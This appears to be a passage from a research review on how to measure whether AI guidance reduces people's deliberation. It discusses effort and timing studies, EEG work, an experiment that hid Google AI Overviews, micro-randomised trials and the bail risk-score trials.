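| **Effort alone** | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| **Effort with AI** | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but they expected to take half as long with AI as they actually did. The time AI saved could have been due to chance, and on the easier tasks AI slowed people down by 10 seconds. AI did reduce effort, but by less than people expected.

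The other study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. The 401 people who made predictions expected AI to save 68.5 seconds, but among the 836 people who did the tasks, times with and without AI did not differ overall. AI lowered their reported effort by 0.61 points. Because the same team ran both studies with similar tasks, this one does not independently confirm the other. Time and reported effort had a correlation of only 0.26, so each accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other, and a study that measures only one can't draw conclusions about both.

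The apparent effect of AI on reported effort can reverse when people choose whether to use it. In the randomised comparison in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, AI lowered reported effort by 0.62 points. When people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99), probably because people turned to the chatbot when they found a task hard. Surveys that compare users with non-users have the same selection problem.

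Experience with AI did not correct people's beliefs about speed, at least within one session. In the third experiment, people who had to do the first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who did the first two alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Regular users in a field study might therefore overstate how much time an assistant saves them, and might overstate it more the longer they use it.

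The mistake about time may not apply to preemptive guidance. In the average AI-assisted task, people spent 48.7 seconds writing prompts and 37.6 seconds reading and using the replies. People don't have to write a separate prompt to get a search summary. If they handled an answer they hadn't asked for in the same 37.6 seconds, they would save about 56 seconds compared with working alone, almost exactly the saving they predicted.

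### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltage changes from brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers can then calculate connectivity, which is how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. They often interpret stronger connectivity as a sign that more of the brain is working together on a task.

The best-known EEG study of AI assistance is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab. Its 54 participants, from universities around Boston, each wrote three short essays on questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used web search without AI answers, and the third had no tools. Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays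 and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Brain connectivity rose in those who gave up ChatGPT, but not to the level of people who had worked without tools from the start, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. It also rose in those who started using ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool reduces engagement. Everyone was rewriting an essay on a topic they had already covered, so familiarity may have affected both results.

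Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue that the evidence is too weak to support conclusions about long-term harm. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual standard is a less strict 80%, but the study's 54 participants are still a small sample for the number of comparisons Kosmyna and colleagues made. They ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would appear significant by chance at a 5% threshold. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for this at least some of the time, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish how consistently.

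The researchers also counted a connection as "significant" only if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few significant connections could still have had strong connectivity overall. By the same count, the ChatGPT group had more connections than the group without tools in the beta frequency band, so the pattern was less consistent than the headline result implies. The paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. On the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues acknowledge the small, local sample and call their conclusions preliminary. A convincing replication would need about three times as many people and a list of planned comparisons published in advance.

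Even a perfect replication would not show that ChatGPT users had judged anything badly. Kosmyna told reporters that higher connectivity can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or mental overload. Stanković and colleagues point out that lower connectivity can mean a change of strategy or lower motivation. It can also accompany skill. In a small 1992 study, Richard Haier and colleagues found that after people had practiced Tetris for weeks, their brains used less glucose while they played, although their scores had risen several-fold.

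The groups were also doing different things. Someone without tools has to plan and type every sentence, while someone with ChatGPT may spend much of the session reading. Kosmyna and colleagues did not separate idea generation from writing, so lower average connectivity could reflect less time spent composing sentences rather than less thought about the question. Trouble quoting an essay has a similar explanation, since people remember their own sentences better than someone else's. The essay questions also had no right answers. Teachers and an AI judge scored the essays, but the score of an essay partly written by ChatGPT doesn't isolate the student's judgment.

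EEG is also impractical for studying everyday use. Few people would wear a cap of electrodes whenever they searched the web, and those who did might think harder because they were wearing it.

### Pairing effort with decision quality

None of the four measures can show whether the missing effort would have improved the decision. Researchers should therefore pair every effort measure with a measure of decision quality, taken from the same people on the same decisions. They should do this even when effort doesn't change. The radiologists who saw an AI's output first spent about as long on each image as those who answered first, yet they reported more of the findings the AI had flagged.

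Overall accuracy is not enough, because most advice from a good assistant is right. The following invented results are for 1,000 code suggestions, of which 100 are faulty, with times close to those that Kuo and colleagues recorded:

| | Developer asked | Suggestion unasked |
|---|---|---|
| **Average time per suggestion** | 100 seconds | 45 seconds |
| **Faulty suggestions rejected** | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
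| **Sound suggestions accepted** | 840 of 900 | 880 of 900 |
| **Right decisions overall** | 900 of 1,000 | 910 of 1,000 |

When developers get unrequested suggestions, they save time and decide correctly slightly more often, but they catch only half as many faults. A researcher who measured only time and overall accuracy would conclude that the scrutiny they skipped was unnecessary.

Response times are also more useful when researchers report them separately for sound and faulty advice. If developers spent 40 seconds on sound suggestions and 90 on faulty ones, they would be noticing that something was wrong, even if their average time had fallen. If they spent 45 seconds on both, there would be no sign that the faults had made them look harder.

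Everyday decisions often have no answer key, so researchers have to assess their quality later or have someone else judge it. For code, researchers can check whether anyone had to repair or remove it within a few months. For health or money questions, experts who don't know which people had guidance can rate a random sample of decisions. Both methods miss some errors, but this matters less if they miss the same share among people with and without guidance.

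With both measures, researchers can also estimate whether the saved effort was worth it. In the invented example, unasked suggestions save 55,000 seconds, or about 15 hours, but let 30 more faults through, which is about 31 minutes saved per extra fault. Leaving aside the 40 extra sound suggestions that developers accept, the quicker decisions are worthwhile if a missed fault takes less than 31 minutes to fix. That could easily be true of a misaligned button but is unlikely for a security hole.

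## AI summaries in web search: a field experiment on unasked answers

Researchers can test what preemptive guidance does in everyday use by removing it from some people's screens at random and changing nothing else. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with Google's search summaries in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They wanted to know whether the summaries take visitors away from other websites, but opening a source is also one step of deliberation, so their results are relevant to whether the summaries make people think less.

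### How the experiment hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to install a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing. The extension first checked each person's browsing history for the previous 20 days, to exclude people who used the computer mainly for surveys. The study included 1,065 people, each for up to two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

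The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 396 in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

When the extension removed a summary, it moved the remaining results up so that no empty space showed that something was missing. The page then looked like any Google page without a summary and loaded about as quickly as the control group's pages (2.02 seconds against 1.97, according to the trade publication PPC Land). In the final survey, more than 95% of both groups said they had noticed no change or were not sure. If people had noticed that summaries were gone, they might have searched more carefully than usual or got an AI answer somewhere else. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, which may have affected how they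 browsed, but this was true of both groups.

The extension also recorded which searches would have shown an Overview, even for people who never saw it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search with and without a summary. Searches that would not have shown an Overview served as a check, because the extension changed nothing on them.

### Fewer visits to other websites

An Overview appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. The main outcome was organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to other websites anywhere on the results page.

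| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview: clicks per search** | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| **Searches that triggered an Overview: share with no click** | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches: clicks per search** | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| **Other searches: share with no click** | 50% | 47% |

The summaries reduced clicks by about 38% (from 0.61 to 0.38) and raised the share of searches with no click by a third, or 18 percentage points. The small differences on other searches could easily be due to chance.

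A revision in June 2026 changed these figures only slightly. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. According to PPC Land's account of the revision, users made 0.37 clicks per search with summaries and 0.62 without, and Overviews appeared on 41% of searches.

People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Among participants who completed the two weeks, the control group averaged 98 searches and the hidden group about five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hidden group opened 7.6 more pages per person from searches that triggered an Overview, or roughly one extra page every two days.

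The averages also imply that people rarely clicked more than one result in a search, even without a summary. With summaries hidden, every 100 of these searches produced an average of 61 clicks, and 46 of the searches had at least one. The remaining 15 clicks were second or later clicks, so at most 15 searches in 100 had more than one. With summaries, the same calculation gives at most 10 in 100. Some people may still have compared sources by searching again or by following links from the first page they opened.

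Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times with the summary and 0.60 times without it. When the summary was lower down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 times without it. People who see ordinary results first may often have picked one before they reach the summary. Or Google, which chooses the position, may put summaries lower on searches where people want a particular website anyway. An experiment would have to randomise the position to tell these explanations apart.

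The type of search mattered too. In the revised results, hiding the summary added an average of 0.26 clicks to informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on searches for a particular site or a purchase, though they had fewer of those.

Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people left that group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google to show plain web results. The participants who remained clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all its searches. But the remaining participants were probably those who minded AI Mode least, so the groups were no longer comparable. The researchers also had to count a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

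### What a missing click can mean

The experiment shows that summaries cause people to gather information from fewer websites, but not whether they weigh what they read less carefully or whether the pages they didn't open would have changed their minds. Zero-click searches include looking up the date of the next full moon, where the summary leaves nothing more to find out. They also include asking whether a swollen calf is dangerous, where someone who stops at the summary may have skipped a check that mattered.

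Reid (2025), who runs Google Search, acknowledges in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people may not click further when they want a quick answer, for example about the full moon. She argues that clicks on other questions have become more valuable, because people use the summary for an overview and then click to learn more. Reid reports that total clicks were relatively stable and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, which Google defines as clicks where the person doesn't quickly go back.

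Reid wrote five months before the experiment began, but the revised paper tests a version of the argument. If summaries mainly prevented pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been better on average. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups, so the lost visits seem to have been much like the others rather than mostly pointless. Google's figures could still be accurate, since they compare all of its traffic with the previous year's, and many other things changed over the year.

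Clicks also don't capture any thinking that people do on the results page. A person might read a summary twice, notice that it conflicts with the headline below and decide not to trust it, without clicking. In *SearchLog*, He, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension that records scrolling, the text under the mouse pointer and the content of any AI summary. They designed it for laboratory sessions, partly because such detailed logs can expose private information. Agarwal and Sen had planned to measure scrolling and time on the results page, but their April paper does not report either. If people with summaries spent much longer on the results page, some of their reading would have moved there from other websites.

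People can also click less per search and still read more overall. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 37,561 people who searched The Washington Post's website in autumn 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer above the usual results. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles per person. Lee and colleagues note that people who don't click may be either satisfied or disengaged. Google's users did not search more, so their clicks fell per person as well as per search.

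### Why equal satisfaction settles little

Both of Agarwal and Sen's main groups gave ratings of about 4 out of 5 for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, takes this to mean that the summaries bring users no benefit. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a research summary on the Indian School of Business website, instead infers from the drop in clicks that people were content with Google's answers and saw no need to go further.

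Neither conclusion follows. Summaries might save people time without changing how they rate Google, and people may stop at a summary because they are busy rather than satisfied. The ratings are even weaker evidence about judgment, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer they believe, and finding that three sources disagree may help them understand the question better but enjoy the search less.

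The survey could detect some differences in satisfaction. People in the AI Mode group rated theirs more than a point lower than the control group did, even though the unhappiest had probably left. So the equal ratings are reasonable evidence that hiding summaries did not make searching much more annoying, but they don't show whether the quality of people's decisions changed.

### How often people open the cited sources

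*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used Pew's March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults, which cover a wider range of people's own devices, to examine what people did immediately after each visit to a results page. They clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They opened a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits.

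Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that the summaries caused the difference, because nobody assigned them at random. Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that this kind of comparison may still come close to the causal effect. In their control group, searches with an Overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63), close to the 38% effect they found by hiding the summaries. However, Overviews appeared on only 18% of searches in the Pew data, so the searches that triggered them may have been more unusual then.

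The Pew figures also contain some measurement error. The researchers reloaded the results pages in April to see which had an Overview, so some people may have seen something different in March. They counted only the first three cited links and only the person's next action. People ended their sessions more often after an Overview (26% against 16%), but the researchers treated leaving the browser for five seconds as the end of a session, so this doesn't show that people had stopped thinking about the question.

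The 1% figure is low, but it depends on the product. In the Washington Post experiment, AI answers raised the share of searches that led directly to a cited article by 14 percentage points. Those readers were on a newspaper's website and may have come for the articles.

### Who checks, and whether checking helps

A click rate is an average, so it may hide large differences between people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. An unrequested chatbot answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for web results or use any other source.

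Eighty-two people opened at least one web page that was not an AI tool for all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open a page, but whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference. Most participants therefore seem to have checked or not checked out of habit, rather than in response to signs of error in a particular answer.

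The average fall in clicks in the Google experiment could mean that everyone opens slightly fewer pages, or that some people have stopped opening any. Agarwal and Sen found one sign that the effect was uneven. Hiding summaries added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among the rest. Reporting how many people never opened a source in two weeks would show more clearly whether some had stopped.

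Yazan and colleagues also found that people who opened more web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results and given the chatbot the most common misleading answer in them, so checking could easily lead someone to a page that repeated the mistake. People may also have opened more pages when they found a question hard, which would hide any benefit of checking. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every opened source as a sign of good judgment.

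The share of habitual checkers is probably lower in everyday life. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers, had a search button in front of them and knew an extension was recording the pages they opened. Yazan and colleagues also excluded people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, and some who opened no pages and gave nearly identical ratings throughout.

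### What people learn over eight days

If people gather information differently, they may also learn less from it. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, tested this by asking people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. They randomly assigned 40 people to ChatGPT and 40 to Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every search to remove AI summaries, and the researchers checked screenshots to confirm this. Participants kept a daily diary and took a test at the end.

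The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 out of 17, compared with 12.86 for the Google group. Mittal and colleagues call this difference a trend because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. The clearest gap was on reading a nutrition label, which 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group got right, but this was one of several questions the researchers tested separately.

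Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished the study. People who disliked writing diaries or using their assigned tool were more likely to leave, so the two groups of finishers may have differed despite random assignment. With so few people, the study can't establish whether ChatGPT impaired learning.

The diaries are more informative about how people searched. People using Google described checking information against another source in 27 of 140 entries (19%), compared with three of 98 (3%) for ChatGPT. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 43 entries, while ChatGPT users never did. Part of this gap comes from the tools themselves, since Google users have to choose a page and so have a choice to write about. Diaries also omit checks that people forget, and answering questions about checking every evening may lead people to check more.

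Despite these differences, about 88% of entries in each group ended with the person satisfied. This is another reason not to use satisfaction to measure how carefully people search.

The ChatGPT group also got advice on request, so the results can't show what happens when a summary appears above links that are still available.

### Testing what searchers know

A repeat of the Google experiment could test people's knowledge directly. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) preregistered clicks, time and scrolling as their main outcomes, along with a survey of attitudes, but no test of what people had learned.

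One option is an unannounced quiz at the end of the two weeks. The extension would pick a few factual searches that had triggered an Overview from each person's history, then ask them for the answers and how sure they are of each. The quiz should accept "I don't know" to record when people suspend judgment. Fact-checkers who did not know which group a person was in would mark the answers. If both groups got 70% right, but average confidence was 85% among people with summaries and 70% among people without them, the summaries would have made people overconfident without making them less accurate.

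Recall needs more careful interpretation because forgetting some information, such as last Tuesday's bus times, does no harm. The quiz should focus on things people would want to remember, such as how to treat a burn.

People's own searches often have no single right answer, so researchers could also give everyone the same few practical decisions to make during the fortnight. They might ask which of two phone contracts is cheaper for a given amount of data, or whether a passport with four months left is valid for a trip to a particular country. These tasks would be less natural, but researchers could directly compare decisions made with and without summaries.

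Researchers could also study the mistakes that summaries already make. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups made about 29,000 searches that triggered an Overview. If 3% of those Overviews contained an important error, researchers would have nearly 900 cases to study, split between people who saw the error and people whose extension hid it. A future extension would need to save the text of every summary, including the hidden ones, so fact-checkers could find the errors. If readers judge summaries critically, wrong ones should reduce clicks less than right ones, because some people would become suspicious and open another page. If both reduced clicks by the same 38%, readers would not be telling them apart before deciding whether to look further.

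## Randomising guidance moment by moment or case by case in daily work

The Google experiment assigned each person to one condition for up to two weeks. Researchers can instead randomise every time guidance could appear, so that the same person might see a summary on one search but not on the next. This is a micro-randomised trial, a design that Predrag Klasnja and colleagues described in 2015 for health apps. They later used it to test HeartSteps, an app that sends messages encouraging people to move more. That trial lasted 42 days and had five decision points a day, according to *Evaluation Methods Applied to Digital Health Interventions*, so the app could randomise each participant up to 210 times.

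### The effect at a single moment

The effect of guidance in such a trial is the average difference in the next outcome between showing and withholding it, at moments when the person is available, given the person's history. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, give a formal definition, which in simplified notation is:

effect at moment t = E[Yₜ₊₁(1) − Yₜ₊₁(0) | Iₜ = 1, Hₜ]

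E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given". Yₜ₊₁(1) is the next outcome if guidance appears at moment t, and Yₜ₊₁(0) is the next outcome if it doesn't. For an office worker, the outcome might be 1 if they open a source before deciding and 0 if they don't. Iₜ = 1 means the person is available, and Hₜ is everything recorded before moment t, including any earlier guidance.

Nobody can observe the same moment both with and without guidance, but randomisation makes the two groups of moments alike on average. If the chance of guidance is always one half, researchers can subtract one group's average outcome from the other's. If the chance varies with the situation, they have to give more weight to outcomes that followed an unlikely assignment. In one of Boruvka and colleagues' simulations, both the chance of treatment and its effect depended on the situation. A standard regression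 estimated the average effect as −0.10, while the weighted method recovered the true value of −0.20.

The availability condition excludes moments when guidance would be unsafe or pointless. HeartSteps sent nothing to people who were driving or already walking. An office assistant would count a moment only if the person had a question and the assistant had guidance to show. It should check this before randomising, so that both groups contain the same kinds of question.

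### Why slow changes disappear

Micro-randomised trials suit effects that appear quickly. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing designs for digital interventions, gives the example of a prompt that might prevent a smoking lapse in the next three hours and recommends other designs for outcomes months later. Researchers can detect somewhat slower effects by measuring the outcome several moments after the guidance. They can also check whether the effect changes during the trial. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* plans to do this to see whether people tire of reminders.

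But the comparison misses any gradual change that affects moments with and without guidance equally. Suppose regular use slowly weakens people's habit of checking sources:

| | Sources opened without guidance | Sources opened with guidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First week** | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| **After six months** | 30% | 24% | 6 points |

The estimated effect is the same in both rows, although people now check less often both with and without guidance. If they stopped checking altogether, the difference would fall to zero and the guidance would seem harmless.

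The estimate also depends on how often guidance appears at other moments. Noti and Chen's participants followed advice much more closely when they received it only some of the time, so a trial that shows guidance half the time may overstate the influence of a product that always shows it. For this reason, Boruvka and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of treatment alongside the effect.

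### How many people and moments a trial needs

Suppose 60 people use an assistant that could offer guidance four times a day for 28 days, and they are available 70% of the time. That gives 60 × 4 × 28 × 0.7 = 4,704 moments, about 2,352 with guidance and 2,352 without. If people open a source before deciding in 40% of cases without guidance and 34% with it, the simple standard error of the six-point difference is:

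√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 2,352 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 2,352) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

This calculation treats every moment as independent, but all the moments come from the same 60 people, and guidance may affect some people more than others. If this doubles the standard error to 2.8 points, the effect is about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A trial of this size would detect a true six-point effect only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 103 people.

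Doubling the standard error is cautious. It implies that the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of about 19 points, so guidance would make some people check sources considerably more often and others far less often.

Randomising each of the 60 people only once would usually be less precise. One group might by chance include more people who habitually check sources, whereas in a micro-randomised trial each person contributes moments both with and without guidance. If lasting differences between people explained a tenth of the variation in source opening, randomising once would give a standard error of about 4.2 points, too large to detect a six-point effect reliably.

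### Trials of AI assistants

Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, ran a five-week trial with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients. After each of 171 sessions, the software randomly chose one of four reviews, which differed in whether they gave AI feedback and whether they asked about the whole session or particular replies the student had given. In the review that gave feedback and asked about particular replies, students saw the AI's alternative beside their own reply and could write a revised version.

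Students rated this combination 5.90 out of 7 for how much they learned, compared with 4.61 for whole-session questions without feedback. They revised 15 of 17 replies when they saw an AI alternative and five of 10 when they didn't. Ten of the 15 revisions mixed the student's words with the AI's, and the other five copied the AI's version. Louie and colleagues take the mixed revisions as evidence that students engaged critically with the suggestions. But the trial did not test whether the revisions were better, so students may have given up good replies. In their next practice session, students who had received this combination made less use of strong questions, one of the skills the course taught.

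Missing data make these results less certain. Students rated only 91 of the 171 sessions and completed the questions about particular replies after 16 of 88. The AI feedback also came after students gave their own replies, so the trial did not test preemptive guidance.

Other field studies come closer to testing preemptive guidance but measure outcomes other than deliberation. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that monitored people's screens and messaged them when they seemed to drift from a task they had named. Over three weeks, 22 people tried this assistant, a simple reminder app and an app that only logged their activity. A language model estimated that they were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. Time off task is not a measure of deliberation, because people can stay on task without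 thinking carefully about it.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a study of 89 patients filling in health history forms. Patients finished 18% faster and reported their symptoms more accurately when explanations of medical terms appeared automatically as they hovered over the terms than when they had to press a help button. The explanations clarified the questions without answering them, so patients still had to recall and judge their own symptoms. The study compared time and accuracy, which can't show whether patients thought less.

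Louie and colleagues believe their trial is among the first micro-randomised trials in health education. Trials that randomise preemptive AI guidance during ordinary work and also measure deliberation seem to be even rarer.

### A risk score that judges saw in half their cases

Much stronger evidence on decisions comes from courts, where researchers have randomised a simpler algorithm case by case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to be released before trial. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing a new crime or a new violent crime. Local rules then convert the scores into a recommendation.

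A clerk numbered cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation, and in odd-numbered cases the judge decided without the printout. The judge had a police account of the incident in every case, and lawyers sometimes added information about the person's job or family.

The preliminary data cover the first hearings of 1,891 people. The judge released 705 people without cash bail in each group, or 74.8% without the score and 74.4% with it, which suggests that the score had almost no influence. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compared the decisions with the recommendations, which staff had calculated for both groups. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. Their counts show what changed:

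| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash bail when the score recommended bail** | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| **Cash bail when the score recommended release** | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The score seems to have led to more bail in some cases and less in others, and the two effects almost cancelled out. A study that reports only the average decision could miss this kind of influence.

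### Comparing the judge, the algorithm and both together

A higher rate of agreement does not show that the judge made better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone who goes on to commit a crime, or sets bail for someone who would not have committed one if released without it. They analyse missed court dates in the same way. Researchers cannot observe the second kind of mistake directly, because they don't know what a person given bail would have done without it.

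Randomisation solves this problem for the comparison between the judge alone and the judge with the score. People who would commit no crime if released should make up the same share of both groups, and the judge either releases them or sets bail:

correct releases + unnecessary bail = everyone who would commit no crime if released

If the score raises correct releases by one percentage point, it must lower unnecessary bail by one point, even though the total amount of unnecessary bail is unknown.

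In Imai and colleagues' counts, correct releases made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, the two changes amount to about 1.7 points fewer wrong decisions, but the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between cases, and also found no significant improvement.

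Ben-Michael and colleagues could also evaluate the algorithm alone, although it never made the final decision in the trial. Its recommendation was recorded for every case. If it agreed with the judge, replacing the judge would have changed nothing. If it recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is known. The outcome is uncertain only when the algorithm recommended release and the judge set bail, which happened in 9.4% of cases without the score and 7.4% with it. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed. They found that following the algorithm alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions.

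This method judges each decision only by what the person would do if released. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) also consider what the person would do after a bail decision, since some people would commit a crime either way. Whether the score then improves decisions depends on how harmful people judge crime and bail to be.

They apply this approach to a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not see the score and 23.6% when they saw it. Their agreement with the recommendations rose by about six percentage points, much as in Wisconsin. But Utah's recommendations were far more lenient than its judges, so greater agreement mostly meant more releases.

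Other algorithms seem to have had similarly limited influence in court. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence and concluded that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One reason may be that judges, like the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, have their own information about each case.

These results do not show how the score affected the judges' deliberation. Utah's judges decided from paper files without a hearing and could search a person's criminal history online. A log of those searches would have shown whether judges searched less when the score came with a summary of the person's record.

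### When guidance affects other moments and other people

Randomising case by case works best if guidance in one case does not affect the next. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over in Wisconsin by checking whether the share of cases with a score on one hearing date predicted decisions on the next. They found no sign that it did (p = 0.71). In their simulations, however, the test had an 80% chance of detecting carry-over only if it multiplied the odds of a harsher decision by at least about 2.7. The test also could not detect slow learning, because a judge who gradually adopted the algorithm's view of which past offences matter would decide differently in cases both with and without a score.

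Guidance can also spread between people. If one person reads an AI summary aloud, a colleague whose summary the software withheld hears it too. This makes the two conditions more alike, so the trial underestimates the effect. Researchers can limit spread by randomising people or whole teams instead of decisions, a distinction that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses to classify existing trials. But this leaves fewer units to compare. Ten teams of 20 people can provide much less information than 200 people who work separately.

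People may also notice that guidance appears only some of the time. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a workplace experiment that kept each worker in one condition, partly because workers who experienced both might respond mechanically to the change. Someone who expects a summary and doesn't get one might reload the page or open a chatbot, and neither would show up in a log that records only source visits.

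### Withholding guidance for longer

To detect slow effects, researchers need to compare people who have had different amounts of guidance over weeks or months. They can do this in several ways, each with its own practical problems:

| Design | Dropout | Consent | Awareness of being watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-term control group:** some people never get the guidance | People who want it may leave or buy a rival product | People can agree in advance to go without it | Usually fades over months, but may return if people notice that colleagues have the feature |
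| **Staggered release:** everyone gets it, in random order | People with late start dates may find their own tools | Managers may agree for a whole office, but each person should be able to refuse logging | A launch can make people pay unusual attention to the tool |
| **Team switching:** whole teams have it for some periods and not others | People may change teams or save work for periods with guidance | Refusing is awkward when colleagues can see who has refused | Each switch reminds people of the study |
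| **Outage:** the service fails unexpectedly | Those still working may be people who couldn't wait | Nobody chose to withhold the tool, but researchers still need permission to use logs | People may not be thinking about a study, but they know the tool has failed |

A long-term control group shows slow change most clearly, and combining it with a micro-randomised trial can separate slow effects from immediate ones. Suppose that after six months, people who have never had guidance open a source in 40% of cases. Those in the micro-randomised trial do so in 30% of cases when the software withholds guidance and 24% when it provides guidance. The immediate effect is a drop of six percentage points, and regular exposure has lowered checking by another ten. If the control group had also fallen to 30%, something other than the guidance would explain the decline.

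Each person stays in one condition, so guidance from one period of the trial can't carry over into another. Habits formed before the trial can still affect the results. People who have used search summaries for years may continue to check few sources after losing the summaries, so it is better to recruit people new to the tool. Guidance can also reach the control group through colleagues' documents and advice, which would make the estimated effect too small. Researchers should ask participants about this and log their use of other AI tools where they allow it.

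In a staggered release, 12 offices might receive an assistant in random order, three each month. In the second month, researchers could compare the six offices that have it with the six still waiting. Seasonal changes in workload would affect both groups, which is an advantage over the simple before-and-after comparisons that some studies of doctors have used.

To avoid bias from carry-over, researchers should compare offices that have just started using the assistant with offices still waiting for it, not with offices that started earlier. If checking is still declining in the earlier offices, comparing against them would make the assistant's effect look too small. Waiting offices may also receive AI-written work from offices that already have the assistant. This design can follow slow changes only while some offices are still waiting, because after that there is no unexposed group.

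Switching the assistant on and off for whole teams reduces the spread of guidance between people who sit together, though teams that work with each other can still share it. Carry-over is a larger problem, because a team that loses its assistant after a fortnight may keep the habits it formed while using it. Researchers can leave out the first few days after each switch, but any skill that has weakened is unlikely to recover in that time. The design therefore suits effects that appear and fade quickly.

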